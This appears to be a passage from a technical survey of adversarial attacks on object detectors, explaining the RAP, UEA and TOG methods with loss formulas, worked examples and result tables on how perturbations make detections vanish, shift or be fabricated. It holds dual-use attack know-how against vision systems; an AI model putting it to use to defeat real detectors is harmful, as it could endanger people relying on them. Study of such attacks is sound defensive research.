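DAG attacks the last step of a two-phase detector, where a classifier labels each proposed region, while Robust Adversarial Perturbation (RAP, also written R-AP) attacks the earlier step that proposes the regions. *Robust Adversarial Perturbation on Deep Proposal-based Models* (Li, Tian and colleagues, 2018) targets the region proposal network (RPN) because most two-phase detectors have one. If the RPN stops supplying good regions, the second stage can detect little, however well it classifies.

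The attack therefore does not use class labels. An RPN classifies both a dog and a bus as "object", and RAP is designed only to make the RPN miss them or misplace their boxes.

### A score term and a shape term

Each proposal j has an objectness score C and four offsets from its anchor. In Faster R-CNN, Δx and Δy move the anchor's center by a fraction of its width and height, while Δw and Δh are the logarithms of the factors that stretch it. RAP minimizes the following sum, written here in the form that Chow and colleagues use, with the squared error spelled out:

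$$L = \sum_{j} z_j\left[\log C_j + (\Delta x_j-\tau)^2 + (\Delta y_j-\tau)^2 + (\Delta w_j-\tau)^2 + (\Delta h_j-\tau)^2\right]$$

The switch z is 1 for proposals that have an IoU above 0.1 with a real object and a score above 0.4, and 0 for all others. The first term falls as the objectness score falls. The other four fall as the offsets approach τ, which Li, Tian and colleagues set to 100,000 for all four. This is far larger than any sensible offset, since an offset of 1 already moves a box by its anchor's full width.

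The shape term is useful because lowering a proposal's score may not remove it. Faster R-CNN passes on its 300 top-ranked regions regardless of their scores, and most anchors lie on empty background with scores close to zero. A proposal whose score drops from 0.9 to 0.39 leaves RAP's sum, so the attack stops lowering it, but it can still rank among the top 300. If the shape term has shifted its box out of place, the second stage still receives a poor crop.

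### One proposal through both terms

The numbers in this example are invented, except τ and the thresholds. Suppose an anchor 100 pixels wide and 200 high is centered at (300, 200), near a pedestrian. The RPN gives it a score of 0.9 and offsets of 0.1, 0, 0.1 and 0. The resulting box is centered at (310, 200), about 111 pixels wide and 200 high, and fits the pedestrian exactly.

The score term is log 0.9, or −0.11. If the attack halves the score to 0.45, which is still just above the threshold of 0.4, the term falls to −0.80.

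Now suppose the score stays at 0.9 and the attack instead raises each offset by 0.5. The box moves to (360, 300) and grows to 182 by 330 pixels. Its IoU with the pedestrian drops from 1 to 0.24. Faster R-CNN training usually treats regions with an IoU below 0.5 as background, so the second stage may well discard this one. The second stage could also recover the detection, because it adjusts the box again and the box still contains part of the pedestrian.

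Halving the score lowers the loss by 0.7, while moving the offsets lowers it by about 400,000. Because τ is so far away, each squared error has a slope of about −200,000 whatever the current offset, which steadily pushes the box right, down and outward. The published formula has no weight to balance the two terms, so unless the code rescales them, the gradient comes almost entirely from the shape term. RAP as described may therefore be much closer to a pure box-shifting attack than its two-part loss suggests.

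### The update and the stopping rule

At each step, the attacker computes the gradient r of the loss with respect to the image and rescales it to a fixed L2 length λ:

$$x'_{t+1} = x'_t - \frac{\lambda}{\lVert r_t\rVert_2}\,r_t$$

Li, Tian and colleagues use λ = 30 on pixel values from 0 to 255. λ sets the total size of each step, and pixels with larger gradients change more, whereas DAG fixes the largest change to any single pixel value. The rescaling removes the gradient's overall size, so only the balance between the two terms matters, which is why the huge τ has such an influence.

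The loop ends when no proposal meets both conditions, when it reaches 210 steps, or when the image becomes too distorted. The measure of distortion is the peak signal-to-noise ratio (PSNR), which Nguyen and colleagues define from the mean squared error (MSE) between the clean and attacked images:

$$\mathrm{PSNR} = 10\log_{10}\frac{255^2}{\mathrm{MSE}}$$

A higher value means less distortion. The limit of 30 decibels is at the lower end of what lossy image compression typically produces and corresponds to a root-mean-square change of about 8 brightness levels. Unlike TOG's budget of 8 levels, it doesn't cap the change to any individual pixel.

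In practice, the PSNR limit never stopped a run. A 640 by 480 color photograph has 921,600 values, so one step changes them by about 0.03 of a level on average. Even if all 210 steps pointed in the same direction, they would add up to 6.6 levels, or a PSNR of 31.8. Li, Tian and colleagues report that every run ended at the 210th step with its PSNR still above 30.

Their report also implies that no run ended early for lack of targets, so in every image some proposals still overlapped a real object and scored above 0.4 until the last steps. This is consistent with the shape term dominating the loss, since a badly misplaced box can keep a high score. Nguyen and colleagues cite a separate evaluation in which RAP needed only 50 to 100 queries per image, so 210 steps may be more than the attack usually needs.

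### Results on COCO

Li, Tian and colleagues attacked the RPNs of five Faster R-CNN detectors, whose backbones were VGG16, MobileNet, ResNet-50, ResNet-101 and ResNet-152. They used images from COCO 2014 and computed mAP at IoU thresholds of 0.5 and 0.7.

The VGG16 detector's mAP fell from 59.2 to 5.1 at IoU 0.5, and from 47.3 to 3.1 at IoU 0.7, when the perturbation was generated using its own RPN. Gaussian noise lowered the detectors' mAP by less than a point. The attack doesn't use the final classifier's loss, yet it reduces the detector's accuracy by more than 90 percent, about as much as DAG does. This is good evidence that a two-phase detector can't work without its RPN.

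The abstract describes RAP as working "in a black-box fashion", and Nguyen and colleagues list it as a black-box attack. However, the VGG16 results are white-box, because the attacker has the RPN's weights. The black-box claim depends on transfer to R-FCN, which was not used to generate any of the perturbations. The most effective single perturbation, generated from the ResNet-101 RPN, lowered R-FCN's mAP from 60.1 to 52.0 at IoU 0.5 and from 50.0 to 40.4 at IoU 0.7.

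The perturbations transferred to two instance segmentation models, FCIS and Mask R-CNN, to a similar degree. The last row of the table is for the sum of the five perturbations, divided by two.

| Perturbation made on the RPN with | FCIS, IoU 0.5 | FCIS, IoU 0.7 | Mask R-CNN, IoU 0.5 | Mask R-CNN, IoU 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 61.0 | 45.8 | 60.3 | 45.6 |
| Gaussian noise | 60.4 | 45.6 | 59.4 | 45.0 |
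| VGG16 | 54.7 | 40.0 | 51.3 | 38.1 |
| MobileNet | 57.6 | 42.4 | 55.5 | 41.9 |
| ResNet-50 | 52.8 | 38.2 | 52.0 | 38.1 |
| ResNet-101 | 50.8 | 36.1 | 51.0 | 37.8 |
| ResNet-152 | 53.4 | 39.1 | 51.9 | 38.8 |
| Half the sum of all five | 45.9 | 32.6 | 43.6 | 31.8 |

ResNet-101's perturbation transfers best to both models, and MobileNet's transfers worst. Even the sum of the perturbations leaves both models with roughly 70 to 75 percent of their clean mAP. At IoU 0.5, the sum lowers R-FCN's mAP by 13.1 points, to about 47.

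DAG's experiments with summed perturbations did not show whether the gain came from combining networks or from adding a larger perturbation. For RAP, Li, Tian and colleagues also plotted mAP against PSNR, which allows perturbations of similar size to be compared. The summed perturbation damaged R-FCN and both segmentation models more than the single ones did across the plotted range of PSNR, so combining networks seems to help.

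The mAP losses at the two IoU thresholds suggest that the shape term may loosen the predicted boxes. ResNet-101's perturbation reduced R-FCN's mAP by 13 percent at IoU 0.5 and 19 percent at IoU 0.7, and FCIS and Mask R-CNN also lost proportionally more at the stricter threshold. Looser boxes would have this effect, but so might a general decline in feature quality. In one of the printed examples, the detector still identifies the object correctly but draws a box of the wrong shape.

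### Whether the attack needs both terms

The 2018 experiments did not test the two terms separately. In *TransRPN*, a 2021 extension of the work by the same group, Li, Chang and colleagues attacked 1,000 COCO images with each loss alone and with both, using 20 sign-based steps and a budget of 15 levels. They also tried a new "feature loss", which makes the network's internal feature maps as different as possible from those of the clean image, without using the RPN's outputs. The table gives the mAP at IoU 0.5, on a scale of 0 to 100, for perturbations made on an RPN with a VGG16 backbone.

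| Loss | Faster R-CNN, VGG16 | Faster R-CNN, ResNet-50 | Faster R-CNN, ResNet-152 | SSD, VGG16 | YOLOv3, MobileNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | 47 | 58 | 63 | 41 | 40 |
| Score term | 2 | 36 | 43 | 34 | 34 |
| Shape term | 2 | 22 | 32 | 29 | 27 |
| Score and shape terms | 2 | 36 | 44 | 34 | 34 |
| Feature loss | 0 | 2 | 4 | 6 | 5 |

Either term alone reduces the detector whose RPN supplied the gradients to 2 mAP. That is too low to show whether combining the terms helps, so a tighter budget would have made a better test. On the other detectors, the shape term alone does more damage than the score term, but strangely, adding the score term cancels that advantage.

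The cause is probably the way *TransRPN* rewrites the shape term. It replaces the distant target τ with the true offsets and pushes the predictions away from them:

$$L_{shape} = \exp\Big\{-\sum_j z_j\big[(\Delta x_j-\Delta\bar{x}_j)^2 + \dots\big]\Big\}$$

The bars mark the true offsets, and the dots stand for the same squared error in y, w and h. If 30 proposals each have a squared error of 1, as the invented pedestrian box would after its move, the exponential is about 10⁻¹³ and its gradient is also tiny. The shape term still works alone, because the attack normalizes the gradient and then uses only its sign, but it has almost no effect when added to a score term of ordinary size. The shape term therefore seems to far outweigh the score term in the 2018 version and to be far outweighed by it in the 2021 version. Neither set of experiments tests the two terms at equal strength.

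Li, Bian and colleagues (2019) introduced the rewritten term in *Exploring the Vulnerability of Single Shot Module in Object Detectors*, as part of an attack that adds faint patches to the background around objects. They argue that pushing away from the known true offsets "should be more effective" than RAP's push toward a large constant, but they don't compare the two. When a prediction is exactly right, the squared distance from the truth has a slope of zero, so their version gives the most accurate proposals no initial push, whereas RAP's constant pushes them from the first step.

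Their patch experiments show that the second stage can repair part of the damage. At IoU 0.5, patches that targeted only the boxes did more harm than patches that targeted only the class scores on seven of eight one-phase detectors, but on only one of five two-phase detectors. Li, Bian and colleagues attribute this difference to two-phase detectors refining each box again after the RPN. At IoU 0.7, however, the box-only patches did more harm on all five two-phase detectors, so the second stage seems to bring boxes back to roughly the right place without restoring their precision.

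Like the earlier RAP attack, *Universal Physical Camouflage Attacks on Object Detectors* (2019) combines a score term with an offset term for the RPN, but it multiplies each proposal's offset error by its score. The attack therefore pushes hardest on the offsets of confident proposals, and less as their scores fall. It also uses absolute error instead of squared error, so a distant target no longer produces a very large gradient.

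### One-phase detectors and the shared weak point

RAP can't run directly on YOLO or SSD because neither has an RPN to supply the proposals in the sum. SSD also lacks the objectness score that the first term lowers. An attacker could write an equivalent loss, since both detectors, like an RPN, predict scores and offsets for many candidates in one pass. Li, Bian and colleagues did this by treating a one-phase detector as an upgraded RPN that scores every class instead of just "object". Such a loss acts directly on the final detections, because a one-phase detector has no second stage to correct the boxes.

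Perturbations transfer weakly despite the resemblance. In the patch experiments, patches made on Faster R-CNN with VGG16 lowered the mAP of SSD with the same backbone only from 48.3 to 46.7, and that of YOLOv3 from 49.0 to 48.7. This may be partly because the patches cover a small part of the image, but the score-term row in the *TransRPN* table also shows modest transfer with perturbations of up to 15 levels across the whole image.

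Two-phase detectors share the RPN's design, but each trains its own weights, and a gradient attack exploits the weights. Li, Chang and colleagues partly acknowledge this when they write that losses on the RPN's final predictions are likely to "overfit" to one RPN. The RPN is a shared weak point in that an attacker who has the weights of any of these detectors can break it through its RPN, but breaking them all with a single perturbation is much harder.

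Li, Tian and colleagues call RAP "universal" because it targets a component common to many models, but the attacker still computes a new perturbation for every image. *G-UAP* (2019) computes a single perturbation that can be applied to many images, which is the usual meaning of "universal". According to Nguyen and colleagues, it lowers the RPN's confidence in the foreground and raises its confidence in the background, so that the RPN mistakes objects for background.

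The feature loss transfers far better, and the evidence suggests that this is because it disrupts the backbone. *TransRPN* instead credits the attack on the RPN, which it describes as the "common bottleneck" of detectors. For VGG16, however, the attacked feature maps come from the third, fourth and fifth convolutional blocks, which belong to the backbone. The perturbation also lowers the mAP of YOLACT, a segmentation model with no RPN, from 49 to 7.

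How well the attack transfers depends heavily on the backbone used to generate the perturbation. Feature perturbations from the VGG16 RPN lower YOLOv3's score to 5, while those from the ResNet-50 RPN lower it only to 17. Sharing an architecture does not guarantee strong transfer, since the ResNet-50 perturbations lower the score of an SSD with a ResNet-50 backbone only from 42 to 31, while the VGG16 perturbations lower it to 16. Li, Chang and colleagues suggest that ResNet's skip connections, which carry signals past some of its layers, may make its gradients less useful against other networks.

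## Unified and Efficient Adversary (UEA), a generator network trained to attack

DAG computes each perturbation from scratch, which takes seconds per image, and its perturbations barely affect one-phase detectors. Wei, Liang and colleagues designed the Unified and Efficient Adversary (UEA) to overcome both limits. They described it in *Transferable Adversarial Attacks for Image and Video Object Detection* (2018) and published a revised version at the IJCAI conference in 2019. UEA is "efficient" because a trained network produces the attacked image in a single pass, and "unified" because the same image is meant to fool both Faster R-CNN and SSD.

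Speed matters most for video. In tests by Wei and colleagues, DAG took 9.3 seconds per image, so attacking one second of video at 30 frames per second would take almost five minutes. They attribute this to the 150 to 200 rounds they say DAG needs for each image, which is closer to DAG's upper limit than to its average of under 50 rounds.

### Gradients during training, one pass afterwards

UEA adapts AdvGAN, an attack on image classifiers from Xiao, Li and colleagues' *Generating Adversarial Examples with Adversarial Networks* (2018). AdvGAN is built from a generative adversarial network (GAN), which trains two networks against each other. The generator produces images, and the discriminator is trained to distinguish them from real ones. AdvGAN adds the classifier under attack as a third network, with fixed weights, and also rewards the generator when that classifier makes a mistake.

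In UEA, the generator takes a clean photograph and outputs an attacked version, which goes to both the discriminator and a Faster R-CNN detector. The gradient of the combined loss flows back through both to the attacked image, and then to the generator's weights. Whereas DAG would use such a gradient to change the pixels of one photograph, UEA uses it to train the generator, which can then attack any number of photographs without computing further gradients.

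Wei and colleagues trained the generator on the 5,011 training images of VOC 2007 and got the best weights after six passes over them. Processing these roughly 30,000 images takes about as many gradient computations as DAG needs to attack 700 photographs, at its average of 41 rounds each with VGG16. The generator therefore saves little computation for an attacker with only a few photographs.

Xiao and colleagues call this setting "semi-whitebox" because the attacker needs the victim's weights during training but not afterwards. The perturbation still depends on the photograph, so it isn't universal.

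AdvGAN can also attack a classifier whose weights are unknown. The attacker queries the victim and trains a substitute network to reproduce its outputs. With a substitute trained once on ordinary images, the attack succeeded on 10.3 percent of images against a ResNet classifier for CIFAR-10, a dataset of tiny photographs. When Xiao and colleagues kept retraining the substitute on the victim's outputs for the generator's latest images, the rate rose to 78.5 percent. UEA instead relies on transfer to attack detectors other than the one it was trained against.

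### The four parts of the objective

The generator minimizes a weighted sum of four losses:

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{cGAN} + \alpha\,\mathcal{L}_{L_2} + \beta\,\mathcal{L}_{DAG} + \eta\,\mathcal{L}_{Fea}$$

The weights below come from the 2018 version. The feature loss has a separate weight for each of the two backbone layers it attacks.

| Loss | What the generator learns to do | Weight |
|---|---|---|
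| Adversarial-network loss | Produce images that the discriminator accepts as clean | 1 |
| L2 similarity loss | Stay close to the original photograph | α = 0.05 |
| DAG class loss | Make Faster R-CNN misclassify its proposals | β = 1 |
| Feature loss | Replace the backbone's features with random ones | η = 0.00002 and 0.00004 |

In its standard form, the adversarial-network loss is

$$\mathcal{L}_{cGAN} = \mathbb{E}_I[\log D(I)] + \mathbb{E}_I[\log(1 - D(G(I)))]$$

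where G(I) is the attacked version of image I, and D is the discriminator's estimate of the probability that an image is clean. If the discriminator gives an attacked image a probability of 0.1, the second term is about −0.1. If the generator improves and the probability rises to 0.9, the term falls to −2.3. The discriminator trains in the opposite direction, to raise the same sum.

The discriminator's loss may help the attack as well as the image quality. On MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits, AdvGAN succeeded on 98.3 percent of images with this loss and 91.1 percent without it, under the same perturbation limit. Wei and colleagues don't report a similar test for detectors.

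The similarity loss is the L2 distance between the clean and attacked images. The class loss is the same as DAG's and is applied to the proposals that score above 0.7, out of a set of up to 2,000.

None of the four losses strictly limits the size of the perturbation, so the generator can make a larger change whenever that lowers the class and feature losses by more than it raises the other two. Xiao and colleagues, in contrast, limited AdvGAN's changes to 8 brightness levels when they tested it on CIFAR-10.

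### Driving backbone features toward noise

The feature loss is what separates UEA from DAG. In the 2019 version it is

$$\mathcal{L}_{Fea} = \mathbb{E}_I\left[\sum_{m}\lVert A_m \circ (X_m - R_m)\rVert_2\right]$$

Xₘ is the feature map that layer m of the backbone computes from the attacked image. Rₘ is a random map of the same size that Wei and colleagues fix in advance. Aₘ contains the attention weights, and the circle means element-by-element multiplication. As the loss falls, the features come to resemble Rₘ, which contains no information about the photograph.

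UEA attacks the outputs of two VGG16 layers after their activation functions: conv3-3 (the third convolution in the third block) and conv4-2 (the second in the fourth). SSD makes its first predictions from conv4-3, the layer after conv4-2, and Faster R-CNN's RPN takes its input from the end of the fifth block, so both detectors depend on the features that UEA corrupts.

The tiny weights on this loss compensate for the size of the feature maps. For a 300 by 300 image, conv3-3 outputs a 75 by 75 grid with 256 values in each cell, or 1.44 million numbers. If each differed from the random map by 10, the unweighted L2 distance would be 12,000. A weight of 0.00002 reduces that to 0.24.

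The attention weights, which Wei and colleagues added in the 2019 version, concentrate the attack on likely objects. For each pixel, they add up the scores of all the RPN proposals that cover it and divide by the total number of proposals. They then map the result onto the smaller grid of each attacked layer. If 20 of 100 proposals cover a pixel on a dog, each with a score of 0.9, that pixel's weight is 0.18. A sky pixel covered by two proposals, each with a score of 0.1, gets 0.002, so an equal feature difference counts 90 times as much on the dog.

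### Results on photographs

Wei and colleagues tested UEA on the VOC 2007 test set against two detectors, Faster R-CNN and SSD300 (SSD with 300 by 300 input), both with a VGG16 backbone. They trained the generator only against Faster R-CNN, so the SSD300 results measure transfer. The table gives mAP on a scale of 0 to 1.

| Images | Faster R-CNN | SSD300 | Seconds per image |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 0.70 | 0.68 | – |
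| DAG | 0.05 | 0.64 | 9.3 |
| UEA, 2018 version | 0.05 | 0.28 | 0.01 |
| UEA, 2019 version | 0.05 | 0.20 | 0.01 |

UEA is as effective as DAG against Faster R-CNN and far more effective against SSD300, and it takes about a thousandth of the time once the generator is trained. The attention weights may explain the improvement between the two versions, but other settings could also have changed.

The printed examples also suggest that the two attacks cause different errors. On five photographs attacked with UEA, Faster R-CNN outputs no boxes at all, while SSD300 outputs none on three and wrong objects on two. With DAG, Faster R-CNN outputs no boxes on two photographs and wrong labels on the other three. Wei and colleagues attribute the missing boxes to the RPN's failure to find usable proposals in the corrupted features. This is plausible, but five photographs are too few to establish how often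 objects go undetected.

UEA's drawback is that its perturbations are more visible than DAG's. In the 2018 version, SSIM was 0.81 for UEA and 0.98 for DAG. Wei and colleagues write that people can't tell the two attacks' images apart, but they show only a few examples and report no test with viewers. In a later independent test, Chow and colleagues found that UEA was weaker against Faster R-CNN than the other three attacks and that its perturbations were much more visible.

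### How much the feature loss contributes

Wei and colleagues credit the feature loss for the transfer to SSD300. To test this, they trained generators with only one of the two attack losses. The results below are from the 2018 version, which had no attention weights.

| Attack loss | Faster R-CNN mAP | SSD300 mAP | SSIM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Class loss only | 0.09 | 0.48 | 0.90 |
| Feature loss only | 0.03 | 0.17 | 0.75 |
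| Both | 0.05 | 0.28 | 0.81 |

The feature loss explains only part of the transfer. With the class loss alone, the generator lowers SSD300's mAP by 0.20, which is half of the full attack's drop and five times DAG's, even though DAG uses the same kind of loss. One possible reason is that a generator has to find changes that work on thousands of photographs, and these may also work on other detectors. The class-loss generator's perturbations are also larger, which may help them transfer. Their peak signal-to-noise ratio of 33.34 decibels corresponds to a typical change of about 5.5 brightness levels, compared with less than one for DAG.

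The class loss also seems to weaken the attack, because the feature loss alone damages both detectors more than the two losses together. However, combining them makes the perturbation less visible. Images made with the feature loss alone have a ratio of 28.83 decibels, or a typical change of about 9 levels, which would exceed RAP's distortion limit.

Since the three generators change the images by different amounts, the table can't separate the effect of the loss from that of a larger perturbation. *TransRPN* is a fairer comparison because all its variants have the same perturbation budget, and its feature loss still transferred best. Adding a loss on the RPN's outputs made the transfer worse, as in UEA. The mAP of SSD with VGG16 was 0.06 under the feature loss alone, 0.09 with the shape term added and 0.14 with the score term added. Li, Chang and colleagues suggest that the extra terms divert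 part of the gradient.

They also ran *TransRPN* on the same implementations of Faster R-CNN and SSD300 that Wei and colleagues had used. In at most 20 steps per image, it lowered their mAP to 0.04 and 0.26, compared with 0.05 and 0.20 for UEA. Ordinary gradient steps can therefore transfer nearly as well without a generator, whose main advantage is speed. But UEA produces images of a fixed size, which an attacker must resize for a detector with a different input size, and resizing can damage the perturbation.

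### Results on video

Wei and colleagues also tested UEA on ImageNet VID, a dataset of short video clips with 30 object classes. They trained Faster R-CNN and SSD300 on its training clips and ran them on every frame of the test clips. UEA lowered Faster R-CNN's mAP from 0.43 to 0.03 and SSD300's from 0.50 to 0.06. SSD300 lost 88 percent of its mAP, compared with 71 percent on VOC, even though UEA was again not trained against SSD300.

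This experiment treats a video as separate photographs. Faster video detectors run only on selected frames and carry the boxes over to the frames in between. Wei and colleagues expect these detectors to fail too, but didn't test them. Failure seems likely if the selected frames have no correct boxes to carry over.

UEA's speed on video is uncertain. At the headline figure of 0.01 seconds per frame, the generator could process 100 frames a second, which is enough for live video. But the paper's video results list a time of 0.3 seconds, without explaining the difference. If that is the time for one frame, UEA processes about three frames a second, while most of the clips run at 25 or 30.

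### Whether shared features explain the transfer

According to Wei and colleagues, UEA transfers because it corrupts features that both detectors use. The experiments fit this explanation but can't show that UEA works on other backbones, because every detector attacked uses VGG16. Wei and colleagues suggest that UEA could "theoretically" attack a large class of detectors, since most have a feature network, but those networks can differ from VGG16.

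"Transferable Adversarial Attacks for Image and Video Object Detection" mentions a detector with a ResNet-101 backbone that reaches a clean mAP of 0.73 on the video dataset. The paper does not attack this detector, on the grounds that its interest is the drop in mAP rather than the starting value. It predicts an even larger drop for a more advanced detector, but the generator had never trained against ResNet features, so that prediction needed testing.

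Their own results also show that a shared backbone isn't enough for an attack to transfer. DAG's perturbations come from the same VGG16 Faster R-CNN, yet they lower SSD300's mAP by only 0.04. The attack's objective and the size of its perturbations must matter too. Chow and colleagues later found that UEA images made on a VGG16 detector also harmed YOLOv3 models with other backbones, and suggested that the high distortion was responsible. UEA's transfer across backbones may therefore be due to large perturbations rather than shared features.

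Other experiments suggest that the backbone matters less. Chen and colleagues found that perturbations transfer between backbones of the same type but different depths, so the match doesn't have to be exact. Li, Chen and Hu (2023), in *On the Importance of Backbone to the Adversarial Robustness of Object Detectors*, limited perturbations to 4 levels and attacked detectors that they had trained to resist such attacks. One was DN-DETR, a detection transformer with a ResNet-50 backbone and a clean score of 49.1 on COCO at IoU 0.5. Perturbations made on two other detectors with ResNet-50 lowered its score to about 34, while those made on three detectors with a different backbone, ConvNeXt-T, lowered it to between 35.3 and 35.9. Sharing a backbone therefore lowered the score by only one or two more points, though the difference may be larger for undefended detectors.

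Feature attacks can also transfer to detectors from a network that isn't a detector. *Enhancing Cross-task Transferability of Adversarial Examples with Dispersion Reduction* (2019) describes an attack on a classifier that makes the values in a feature map as similar to one another as possible. The resulting flat map contains as little information about the photograph as UEA's random one. In VGG16, attacks on conv3-3 were among those that transferred best, which supports UEA's choice of the same layer. Li, Chang and colleagues tested this attack on COCO images of 224 by 224 pixels, and it lowered the mAP of YOLOv3 with a MobileNet backbone from 0.18 to 0.06. Their own feature attack, made on an RPN, lowered the mAP to 0.03 and needed at most 20 steps instead of 1,000.

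UEA needs a complete Faster R-CNN for training, because its class loss and attention weights both depend on proposals. The attack in *With Great Backbones Comes Great Adversarial Transferability* (2025) needs only the pretrained backbone the victim was built on. It repeatedly changes the image to push the backbone's features away from those of the clean image. Many detectors start from public backbones, so an attacker could try this without access to the finished detector. But fine-tuning may change the features enough to weaken the attack.

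Later generators for attacking classifiers also target features. *Devling into Adversarial Transferability on Image Classification* (2026) describes one, Learning Transferable Adversarial Perturbations, that maximizes the distance between the clean and attacked feature maps instead of aiming for a random map. In the review's tests, generator-based attacks transferred across varied classifiers, but their success depended on the training objective.

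## Targeted Objectness Gradient (TOG) attacks, which make objects vanish, appear or change class

Targeted Objectness Gradient (TOG) requires only the loss function used to train the detector, whereas DAG, RAP and UEA rely on the proposals of a two-phase detector, either to compute each perturbation or to train a generator. TOG also lets the attacker choose whether real objects vanish, false ones appear, or real ones change class.

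Chow and colleagues first described TOG in a technical report in November 2019 and posted a revised version in April 2020, with results for YOLOv3 and SSD. In July 2020, they added an untargeted attack and results for Faster R-CNN, and redefined two of the earlier attacks. *Adversarial Objectness Gradient Attacks in Real-time Object Detection Systems* (Chow, Liu and colleagues, 2020) also uses the method to make visible patches.

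### A false list of objects

TOG starts from the clean image and repeatedly takes a signed gradient step on it, clipping every pixel value to within ε of its original after each step. It stops when it reaches its goal or runs out of steps. The loss measures how far the detector's output is from a list of objects with their boxes and classes, in the same format as the annotations of a training image. The list contains the real objects during training, but an attack usually uses a false one and changes the image to move the output closer to it. Flipping the sign of the loss moves the output away from the list instead.

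Suppose a photograph shows a pedestrian and a stop sign. If the target list of detections is empty, the attack tries to hide both. If the list keeps both boxes but labels the stop sign "umbrella", the attack tries to change only that label. *On Feasibility of Intent Obfuscating Attacks* (2024) uses TOG to hide a single object by deleting only that object's entry from the list. If the stop sign's entry is deleted, the pedestrian's entry still counts in the loss, so hiding the pedestrian as well would raise the loss.

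The attacker can build the list from human annotations or, for a new photograph, from the detector's own output on the clean image.

The table shows how the definitions changed between April and July.

| Attack | April 2020 | July 2020 |
|---|---|---|
| Untargeted | – | Raise the full loss for the real objects |
| Vanishing | Lower the full loss for an empty list | Lower the objectness loss for an empty list |
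| Fabrication | Raise the full loss for the clean detections | Raise the objectness loss for an empty list |
| Mislabeling | Lower the full loss for a list with wrong labels | Same |

### Hiding objects with an empty list

In YOLOv3's loss, a candidate with no assigned object contributes only a penalty on its objectness score, −log(1 − C). If the list is empty, no candidate has an assigned object, so the full loss in the April version reduces to a sum of this penalty over all S candidates:

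$$\mathcal{L}(x', \varnothing) = -\lambda_{noobj}\sum_{i=1}^{S}\log(1 - C_i)$$

The July version keeps only the objectness loss, but for YOLOv3 this gives the same attack as the April version. The weight λ, which sets how much empty boxes count, multiplies the whole gradient by a constant, and the sign function removes that constant. The vanishing attack also has similar results in both versions, lowering the mAP of YOLOv3 with a Darknet53 backbone to 0.31 in April and 0.32 in July.

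The formula also determines how much weight the attack gives each candidate. A detector computes the objectness score C from a raw score, or logit, s, as C = 1/(1 + e⁻ˢ). The slope of −log(1 − C) with respect to s is C, so a candidate with a score of 0.95 gets 95 times the weight of one with a score of 0.01. RAP's score term, log C, has a slope of 1 − C, so it gives the least weight to the most confident proposals.

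Objects are hard to hide because several overlapping boxes can detect the same one, and this weighting helps with that problem. If the best box on a pedestrian loses confidence, the neighboring boxes that would replace it after NMS still have high scores, so the next step mainly tries to lower those. TOG includes every candidate from the start, while DAG needs thresholds to decide which proposals to attack.

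### A toy case with a linear detector

A simplified calculation shows how a change of at most 8 brightness levels can erase a confident detection. This is a toy case, because real detectors aren't linear. Suppose the objectness logit of one candidate is a weighted sum of all the pixel values:

$$s = \sum_i w_i x_i + b$$

A color image of 416 by 416 pixels has 416 × 416 × 3 = 519,168 values. To lower s as much as possible, the attacker lowers every value with a positive weight by ε and raises every value with a negative weight by ε. All the changes then work in the same direction. If the mean absolute weight is 0.0003 and ε is 0.031, the logit changes by

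$$\Delta s = -\epsilon\sum_i |w_i| = -0.031 \times 519{,}168 \times 0.0003 \approx -4.8$$

A score of 0.95 corresponds to a logit of about 2.9. The attack lowers the logit to −1.9, which corresponds to a score of 0.13. Each pixel value contributes only about 0.00001 to the drop in the logit, but the image has more than half a million pixel values.

Random noise doesn't have this effect. If every weight has the same size and each value moves up or down by ε at random, most of the contributions cancel. The logit typically changes by 0.031 × 0.0003 × √519,168, or about 0.007, and the score stays at 0.95. This is consistent with the shuffling control for DAG, in which a rearranged perturbation of the same size did almost no damage.

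A score of 0.13 is well below a confidence threshold of 0.7, but to get below a threshold of 0.01, the attacker would have to lower the logit by about 7.5.

Real attacks are harder than the toy case in some ways. The perturbation has to lower the scores of many candidates at once, and the best change for lowering one score may raise another. Pixels that are already black or white can change in only one direction.

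### Why the attack takes ten steps

In a linear model, fixed weights determine the gradient's direction, so a single step of size ε would be the best possible attack. In a neural network, the gradient changes as the image changes, and a large step in the initial direction can overshoot. TOG therefore takes up to ten steps of α = 0.008 and recomputes the gradient each time.

A value that rises to its upper limit in four steps has six steps left for corrections. Those six steps can lower it by 0.048, to 0.017 below its original level, but it would need eight to reach the lower limit.

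Many values seem to change direction or stop early. In July, Chow and colleagues reported the L2 distance between the clean and attacked images for each attack. For vanishing on YOLOv3 with Darknet53, that distance corresponds to a root-mean-square change of about 0.02, or 5 brightness levels, even though about 98 percent of the pixels changed. If every value had ended at its limit, the root-mean-square change would be 8 levels.

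Jayasundara, Mohamed and colleagues (2026) still used these settings in *Corrupting Attention*, attacking detection transformers with a budget of 8/255 (0.031) and ten signed steps of 2/255 (0.008). They first added random noise within the budget to the clean image. They also replaced the detection loss with one that disrupts the detector's attention layers, which they argue does more damage than attacking its output alone.

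### Two ways to invent objects

The two definitions of fabrication produce very different attacks. Under the April definition, the attacker raises the full loss for the detector's clean output. This increases the objectness of empty boxes, because their loss, −log(1 − C), grows with C. But it also lowers the objectness of the boxes on real objects, shifts those boxes and makes their labels less accurate, so the attacker is trying to remove true detections as well as add false ones.

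In July, Chow and colleagues used nearly the same loss for their untargeted attack, with the real objects in place of the clean detections. This loss is a poor definition of fabrication because attacks that use it don't always produce false objects. In their printed examples, Faster R-CNN output false objects on three attacked photographs but nothing on a fourth, of two cats.

The July definition of fabrication is the vanishing attack in reverse. It raises the objectness loss for an empty list, which pushes up the score of every candidate. The slope is again C, so the first steps push hardest on boxes that already have fairly high scores, mostly on and around real objects. An empty box with a score of 0.001 barely counts at first, but its weight grows with its score, so later steps push harder on it.

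The July definition of fabrication lowers mAP more than the April one. The fairest comparison is between results for the two detectors that had the same clean mAP in both papers. Fabrication lowered the mAP of YOLOv3 with Darknet53 to 1.41 in April and 0.25 in July, and that of SSD512 (SSD with 512 by 512 input) to 8.34 in April and 0.50 in July. Perhaps the April attack is weaker because it uses part of its budget to move boxes and change labels.

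False boxes alone probably don't explain an mAP of 0.25%. If the detector still found every real object, it would take about 400 higher-ranked false boxes per object to bring AP down that far. Some true boxes are probably missing too. NMS could be one cause, since it deletes a true box that overlaps a higher-confidence false box of the same class.

TOG-fabrication is "targeted" only in that the attacker chooses the type of error, not what the false objects are or where they appear. *Object-fabrication Targeted Attack for Object Detection* (2022) observes that existing attacks aimed at a specific class all worked by relabeling objects that the detector had already found. TOG's update rule would also let an attacker add an invented stop sign to the list and lower the full loss, but Chow and colleagues don't report trying this.

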